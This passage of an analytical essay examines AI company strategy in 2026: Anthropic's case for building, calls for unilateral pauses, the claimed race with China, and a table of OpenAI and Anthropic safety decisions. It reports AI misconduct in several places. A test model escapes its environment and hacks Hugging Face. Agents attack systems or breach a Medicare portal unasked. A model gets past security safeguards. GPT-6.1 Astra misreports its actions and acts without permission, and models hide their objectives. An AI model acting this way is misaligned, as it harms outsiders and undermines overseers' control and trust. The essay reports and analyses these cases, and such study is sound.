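If a Mars settlement were ready at the start of the century and protected perfectly against the first three, it would remove about 0.11 percentage points from the century's total risk, which Ord puts at 1 in 6. Protection against pandemics could reduce risk far more, so the case for Mars depends more on pandemics than on asteroids. AI is the risk that Mars is least likely to protect against. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis reportedly told Musk in 2012 that intelligent machines could follow people there, and SpaceX has itself been building AI since it acquired xAI.

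The benefit of a settlement would also go almost entirely to people who do not exist yet. If a supervolcano killed everyone on Earth, only the settlers and their descendants would survive. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has little reason to accept injuries or falling debris for the sake of a settlement.

Counting future people produces the opposite problem. Suppose the settlement would fully protect humanity from supervolcanoes, and use Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. Ord's estimate of that risk works out to about one in nine billion per hour, so each hour of delay would lose roughly a million lives in expectation. Spending an hour to find straps for LeBlanc's trailer would then have been wrong. But an hour lost in McGregor does not delay a city on Mars by an hour, and accidents also cause delays. NASA flew no shuttles for 32 months after Challenger and for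 almost 30 months after Columbia.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would increase the danger of extinction. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it, a problem Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised in 1994. Because the risk of a natural impact is so small, even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the protection. Deudney also expects settlements to diverge from Earth in their interests and eventually their biology, which would make war more likely. Life in sealed habitats could favor tyranny because the authorities would control the air.

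Most of these dangers require a large presence in space, so they give little reason to stop a first landing on Mars. Treaties might also limit some of them, as they have limited nuclear weapons. But SpaceX counts benefits from the same distant future, so it can't dismiss Deudney's risks as too remote. The risks are also hardest to avoid in the kind of settlement the company wants. To serve as a backup, a colony would have to be able to survive without Earth. It could then also survive a war that destroyed Earth, so it would have less reason to keep the peace than a colony that needed Earth's supplies.

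## Should a company that fears advanced AI build it?

Dario Amodei was studying the risks of AI by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. In his November 2026 essay, he recalls that the "basic, haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all became more urgent because there were no easy answers. He decided that a careful company could make everyone's AI safer, including its rivals'. Some people who share his fears think Anthropic should now stop, at least until it finds out whether others will follow.

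### Amodei's case for building

Amodei rejects the idea that AI's danger is fixed, because so much depends on the developer. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well its staff can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI could also help defend against AI that someone else built carelessly. Amodei writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

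One careful company would achieve little if its rivals stayed careless, so the argument also depends on the race to the top. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its risk reports help the public judge the industry. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

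Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in trying to lead the field. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, so leading is not essential to his argument. Anthropic therefore has to show that the added influence it gains by leading justifies speeding up AI development.

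Amodei (2026) also thinks that refusing to build AI would lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He argues that not building AI would deny people such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

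The September essay called for slower progress, an idea that Amodei thinks made little sense when others proposed it in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He now thinks that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

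The bacteria comparison partly justifies building, since nobody could study today's models until somebody had made them. But it assumes that the industry can slow down once extra time becomes valuable. If years of fast growth have left more companies competing for more money, slowing down is harder in 2026 than it would have been in 2023. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing only for himself, distinguishes three things developers need: better safety techniques, good estimates of risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Building at the frontier probably helps with the first two, but its effect on restraint is more doubtful because investors expect growth.

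### The exchange with Nathan Calvin

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine things Anthropic had done over the past year that seemed hard to square with its warnings. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Among other things, Anthropic had a team designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and was spending heavily to accelerate AI research, with Claude now "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. It had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. In a letter it later walked back, it had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration.

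Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and improved safety. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger protections against their use for hacking. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He also said its safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that rivals sometimes cited them to sell their own models. He called the chips and computing deals on Calvin's list ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the change to the company's commitments as necessary flexibility, but accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the comment better.

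Both lists can be accurate. Amodei's shows that Anthropic will give up money for safety, which is evidence of sincerity. Calvin's suggests that Anthropic is also speeding up AI development, which a sincere company could do too. Amodei wrote that much of what Calvin criticized follows from Anthropic's basic strategy. Anthropic's own conduct is a poor test of that strategy, and its rivals' conduct is a better one, because a company that thinks it must be at the frontier to improve safety can count almost any commercial success as a gain for safety. Ben Thompson (2026), a business analyst, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively.

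### Have rivals copied Anthropic's safety practices?

The clearest candidate for Anthropic's influence on its rivals is the safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. But rivals might have written similar documents without Anthropic's example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked several companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

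A newer test involves embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to hosting them in September 2026, and Amodei reports that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. That is encouraging, but the recommendation doesn't mean rivals will let assessors in.

The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) calls Anthropic's approach deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Because it comes from a critic, this concession is stronger evidence than a chief executive's account of what recruits told other companies. The effect could matter a great deal, since in the entry model even a small improvement by rivals was worth almost half as much as the newcomer's own extra care.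 But nobody knows whether published frameworks have lowered any company's risk by even one point.

Whether a practice spreads probably depends on how much it disadvantages the companies that adopt it. Recruits may admire strict biological safeguards, but if rivals can win customers by advertising looser ones, competition pushes standards down. Companies can also follow a rival that weakens its commitments. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop even if others did not, its rivals gained an excuse not to make one. Similarly, players in the laboratory race run by Fernández Domingos and Han were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so.

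### Has Anthropic sped up the field?

Anthropic's early policy was more cautious about leading. In 2023, it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap with other public models had narrowed. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes an old interview in which Amodei said, "I think we shouldn't be racing ahead". Some early supporters took this to mean that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art, although not everyone who joined the company had that impression. Many of these supporters were confused when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 and presented its results as better than GPT-4's. By October 2026, Amodei was telling Calvin that the race to the top was "hugely more effective" if the company practicing it was at the frontier.

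A company can speed up a field by attracting investment, by proving that a product sells and by giving rivals something to beat. Amodei concedes that leading has some effect of this kind. Its size is hard to estimate because, if Anthropic had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and its investors might have backed another company. Nobody has measured the most relevant quantity, which is how many months sooner dangerous systems will arrive because Anthropic exists.

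The sacrifices on Amodei's list do not help much with that number. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by delaying the release of Mythos, but the delay slowed the field only if an earlier release would have helped or provoked rivals. A company can also still use a model in its own research while delaying its release.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to help build stronger ones. Lifland estimates that applying a 60- to 90-day waiting period to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, while a 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two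 or three days. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that how much a company sacrifices is a poor guide to how much time everyone else gains.

### How much time would a lead buy?

A careful company in the lead could stop just short of superintelligence and work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The writer Scott Alexander (2026) describes such a plan in *Against SURA* as a fallback if attempts at a global pause fail. Companies that took alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest careless competitor lasted. At the last possible moment, they would release a superintelligence they hoped was safe. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the world can't agree on a pause in time.

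CA23 thinks Anthropic is following a version of this plan and racing toward the most capable AI it believes it can control. Anthropic would use up its lead on alignment research, then finish building superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Amodei's "several-month" figure refers to the company's lead earlier in 2026, before it gave up part of it, so both estimates could be right.

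Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. If it took three years, a one-month lead would cover a thirty-sixth of the time needed, and a six-month lead a sixth. Leads that short are enough only if researchers have already solved most of the problem, or if AI can do years of safety research in weeks. Under Alexander's plan, AI would do much of this work, which is why the companies would wait until their models were nearly superintelligent. But they would be relying on models that nobody had yet shown to be trustworthy. Lifland calls the companies' plans to have AI speed up safety research "nebulous".

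A lead can still make a company safer before that final stage. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies can reduce risk by monitoring their models more closely or delaying when a situation looks dangerous, but only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and companies would take more risks. (The AI startup Mechanize sponsored the post, although Decker says this did not affect the views in it.) The model by Armstrong and colleagues also implies that a larger lead allows more precautions. But the model's leader takes every precaution its lead allows, whereas a real company might use the same lead to increase its profits.

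Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which would leave time for careful companies to build up a lead. Someone who thinks the danger could arrive next year has much less reason to wait for that.

### Should one company stop alone?

SURA is Alexander's name for the strategy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness. As he describes it, its supporters think that companies that take alignment seriously have a duty to stop, their employees have a duty to quit, and countries should restrict AI, even if everyone else carries on. Alexander supports work toward a global pause, but he argues that if the careful companies leave and no pause follows, only careless ones will be among the leading developers when superintelligence arrives.

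In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the world should prepare for the failure of a global pause but thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the two strategies. Mowshowitz argues that people who quit and raise the alarm make a pause more likely, and expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even if no pause comes. He also puts the burden of proof on the builders, arguing that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

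Geoffrey Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company can stop alone without leaving the field. In Irving's version, the company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps that it has also stopped smaller experiments meant to make models more capable. It keeps its staff and moves them to alignment research or to its existing products. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, then works with other companies and countries to improve the definition. If nobody else pauses, it resumes training.

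Stopping for good can require a higher chance that others will follow than a conditional pause does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a short pause adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe if nobody joins, because a less careful rival gains ground, and removes 5 points if others do. The company should then pause if the chance of others joining is above one in six. If leaving the field permanently would add 5 points if nobody followed and still remove 5 if others did, the chance would have to be above one in two.

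Irving also disputes the claim that it is always easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause. To keep such a promise, companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which they tend not to do. His own proposal has some of the same difficulty, because the company must eventually decide whether anyone has followed. A rival could claim to have slowed down when it had only finished a training run. Embedded evaluators would make such claims easier to check.

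The length of the lead also matters. A company that is three weeks ahead might fall behind during a two-month pause and lose some of its influence over rivals. But Lifland estimates that three weeks is too little time for safety research to make much difference, so by pausing the company would mainly lose influence and revenue.

The AI Futures Project favors a pause as a first step in negotiations. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer was serious, then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei's September plan includes coordination with China, but he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

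Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not claim to know whether it is acceptable to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the name So8res (2026), he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power "to change the circumstances". A company that says it can't stop the race would therefore have to work against it, even when the race suits its business.

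Anthropic has done some of this by supporting regulation and calling for slower progress, but Soares thinks it falls short of its own ideals. He complains that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September interview whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon's recent resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately. Amodei should have answered the question plainly, because voters and governments are better placed than Anthropic to stop its rivals, and they need to know how dangerous the people building AI think it is.

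### Is China racing to build superintelligence?

Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That would give American companies a reason to hurry only if such a state were trying to build it and were close enough to succeed. He and other American executives usually have China in mind.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that AI development does not yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studied the rhetoric of the race and concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

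China wants to be strong in AI, but that does not necessarily mean its government has decided to build superintelligence before anyone else at whatever risk. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a one-trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. Executives at Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, have spoken of working toward superintelligence, though a company's ambitions are not necessarily government policy.

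Public behavior is also a weak guide to secret plans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes reporters who said that President Biden's senior officials were far blunter in private than in public about wanting to keep China from winning. Chinese officials may be just as guarded. Governments can also misjudge a rival's plans for years, as the United States did with Germany's atomic bomb program. The evidence that China is not racing is therefore a reason for some doubt about the race, but it isn't strong enough to rule one out.

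The evidence on capability is more favorable to Amodei's premise. In October 2026, according to Constantin, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February, so the gap on this one skill was about eight months, or four counting from general release in June. Anthropic's newer models may have been further ahead, and GLM-5.3 may have been weaker at other things.

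If the American lead is about eight months and China keeps going at full speed, the United States can slow down by at most that much before losing its lead. Waiting periods like those Amodei proposes might fit within that limit, but the many years Lifland thinks necessary would not, which is why Lifland considers an international agreement likely to be essential. The limit could be somewhat longer if Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, because slower American progress would give them less to learn from.

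American policy has not always matched the talk of a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Many who talk about the AI race stand to gain from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed some regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing at which Senator Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

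A claim can be true even when the person making it stands to profit from it. Amodei also supports export controls and refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, which loses Anthropic customers. Still, the profit motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't have one, as it would have been with the missile gap.

A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. That would make the problem easier to solve in one respect, because a single government could slow all of those companies at once. But it could do so only if it believed that China would not overtake them in the meantime, so exaggerating the Chinese threat could block the most practical way to slow the American companies.

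Talk of an AI race with China could also help cause one, as in the assurance game. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is war, because each side might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and because governments might let machines make more decisions about nuclear weapons. The third is that hurried developers might lose control of superintelligence, in which case neither country would win.

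Some people think the last danger is a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a comfortable lead, the United States could use some of it to work on safety and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms, and that the American government would care enough about safety to use its lead that way. They also doubt that an American monopoly would remove the danger of tyranny, since it could empower a dictator at home.

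Less ambitious cooperation may be possible in the meantime. Amodei has welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other agreements fail, because it would increase the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it.

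## What have AI companies done when speed and caution conflicted?

A company that says safety comes first can show it when a precaution would take up time or computing power, or lose it customers. The table lists decisions OpenAI and Anthropic made in such situations about teams, training and releases.

| Date | Decision | What caution cost, or would have cost | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
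| May 2024 | OpenAI closed its Superalignment team | A fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 | Other research groups would take on the work |
| February 2026 | OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team | The time of six or seven staff | Routine reorganization |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations | Sales and part of its lead | The model's hacking ability |
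| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | Later releases and extra computing power for monitoring | Safeguards had to catch up |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, then held back GPT-6.1 Astra | An October release | Missing safeguards and poor test results |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next large training run until January and adopted a 14-day wait | At least six weeks on that run | A higher standard of security and alignment |

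### The teams OpenAI closed

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team and set a goal of finding ways to control AI far more capable than people within four years. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company explained that it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research, without mentioning competitors.

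Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more and never came close to giving it the promised 20%. Keeping the promise would have left less computing power for products and other research. But the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips.

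OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team is weaker evidence of haste. The company created the team in September 2024 to explain its mission to employees and the public, not to test models. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. Closing such a small team freed hardly any resources, and OpenAI did not cite competition or its mission to justify the closure.

### Keeping Mythos from most customers

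When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, it gave early access to organizations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Amodei told Calvin that the company gave up part of its lead by waiting until June to make such models generally available.

Anthropic cited its rivals as a reason to prepare. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) describes the company's June 2 announcement extending the program to about 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected that within 6 to 12 months many other companies might have models of the same class and might release them without similar safeguards. If so, Anthropic could not give defenders more time to prepare by holding back its own model for longer.

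The restriction may also have been good advertising, since refusing to sell a product can make it sound more powerful. When Amodei proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. But any publicity came with lost sales, because for months Anthropic did not sell the model to most of the customers who wanted it.

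While most customers waited for Mythos, Anthropic's own engineers relied heavily on Claude. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's internal repositories, according to Fudan University's summary of a company report. The share had been in single digits before early 2025. Engineers were also adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, although this does not mean that research went eight times as fast.

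### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yang Chen reported on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had monitoring tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but had not used them in this test because it had underestimated the model, a mistake it could have made without believing in a race or a mission.

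OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have "Critical" hacking ability as reasons for slowing its training. The company's safety policy requires protections during the development of a model at that level, not just before release. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources into safety work. Two years earlier, its Superalignment team had reportedly been unable to get the resources it was promised.

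Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported on the Chinese news site Yicai that OpenAI estimated monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. The pause also came at a bad time commercially. Liu cited reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second quarter, when revenue grew from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion but the operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Altman appealed to the mission in favor of caution, saying that getting AI safety right mattered more than any company's momentum.

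He also said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. By September 11, the company had launched GPT-6 Astra. Some of the online commenters Liu quoted suspected the pause was marketing, and others wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company paused for safety or for another reason.

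A chip shortage may have lowered the commercial cost of further pauses. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. At the same time, heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by pausing training if it can use the training chips to serve them. This incentive can't explain the August pause, which began before Astra's launch.

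Later in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got past security safeguards (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more likely to act without asking permission. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead.

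OpenAI gave up a more capable model that was nearly ready, which is strong evidence that its safety staff could stop a release. The decision is weaker evidence about the company's motives. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and a firm with no interest in humanity's future might also refuse to sell an assistant that misleads its customers. The announcement also came the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House, when OpenAI had an extra reason to look responsible.

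### Telling Australia late

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

Telling Australia sooner would have embarrassed OpenAI somewhat and perhaps led to stricter regulation, but it would hardly have delayed a model, and no rival would have overtaken OpenAI as a result. The mission-based justification therefore doesn't work here, even for someone who accepts all its premises about the future.

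OpenAI may have needed time to find out what its agent had done, as it did after the Hugging Face incident. The dates alone can't show whether the company detected the breach late or reported it late. If OpenAI knew for most of that time, its silence would reflect worse on the company than the breach, because it would have chosen to withhold the news for months, whereas the agent's misbehavior could have been an accident.

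### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this finding with Amodei's calls to slow down.

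METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
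| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Each use of Claude in research could speed up the next, so Anthropic could go faster without making a single major decision to do so. The company could have limited that use, but until November it had mostly asked for limits that would bind everyone. That is consistent with Amodei's argument that slowing alone would hand the lead to rivals, but also with a desire to keep Anthropic's own lead.

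METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", using the AI race as a reason to disclose less. A company worried about reckless rivals would make these redactions, but so would one protecting its trade secrets. Anthropic did let METR see the evidence and say publicly that its conclusions relied on redacted material, which a company interested only in secrecy would have avoided.

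An earlier disclosure is harder to defend on those grounds. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Telling the public "about 2, and possibly more" would have given readers a better idea of what Anthropic knew without helping rivals much.

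### What Anthropic told investors, and what it did next

In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" and of more specific risks. Nolan reports that the company said its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", so models that misbehave inside Anthropic could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. Models had also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

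These dangers to humanity come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help build more capable ones. But in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, "closing the loop" in this way is also Anthropic's core business plan, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. He also concludes that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but wanted other steps to slow development to apply to the whole industry.

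The company connects those two warnings by pointing to competition, which is the replacement argument again. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and has $131 billion on hand. It could easily afford a delay of several weeks, but it would need much more revenue or investment to pay for the computing power.

A prospectus is a poor guide to what executives believe. Lawyers include remote dangers because investors may sue over a risk the company left out, while executives selling shares want to sound reassuring. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle a risk as unusual as the end of civilization.

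In September, after Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied that Coxon was correct. The State of AI quotes him as saying, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger had little commercial reason to say this weeks before a share sale. His statement is good evidence that at least some senior staff sincerely hold this fear, but it also makes the acceleration harder to defend.

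On November 30, a little over a month after filing the prospectus, Anthropic announced two steps it was taking alone. The first was to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company wanted to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it had not made enough progress by January. The second step was to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

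The waiting period is the more interesting of the two because it restricts the loop the prospectus treated as essential. Amodei called it an experiment. Lifland calls it useful practice and estimates that it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if Anthropic kept it throughout AI's takeoff.

Amodei did mention rivals, but mainly to show how much Anthropic was giving up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller given METR's estimate that progress is 1.9 times as fast as it was. At that rate, a company that stopped all research for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 1.7 years, and Anthropic stopped only one kind of work.

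Readers of that post disagreed about how much Anthropic was sacrificing. One asked whether it had just finished pretraining models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would make the sacrifice larger than the six weeks alone. Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision would help settle this, but it is not public.

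Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the decision. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had suggested that analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot. One day's trading can't show that investors liked the decision, since other news also moves prices, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders make caution impossible.

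### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The record is thinner for the other large developers, and the best-documented cases are from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, about three weeks before publishing its first safety document on the model. It explained the timing by calling the release experimental and did not appeal to humanity's future. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul to be open about safety, while Google said it was keeping its public commitments.

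xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and started xAI the same year. He explained that he would pause AI if he could, but since that seemed unrealistic, he wanted to build it well. That is the replacement argument, and it is a reason to take more care than rivals do. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it.

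Meta shows that a company can hurry without a mission to save civilization. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for rolling out chatbot companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Meta did not comment on it. The following month, Zuckerberg said publicly that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but being too slow to reach superintelligence was the greater risk.

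### Belief, money or competition?

If belief in the mission drove these decisions, companies would sometimes accept losses that bring them no commercial benefit. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos and its November delay are the closest examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. He adds that circumstances sometimes dictate its choices in ways outsiders can't see. The same belief can also favor speed, since Anthropic thinks it has more influence on safety when it leads.

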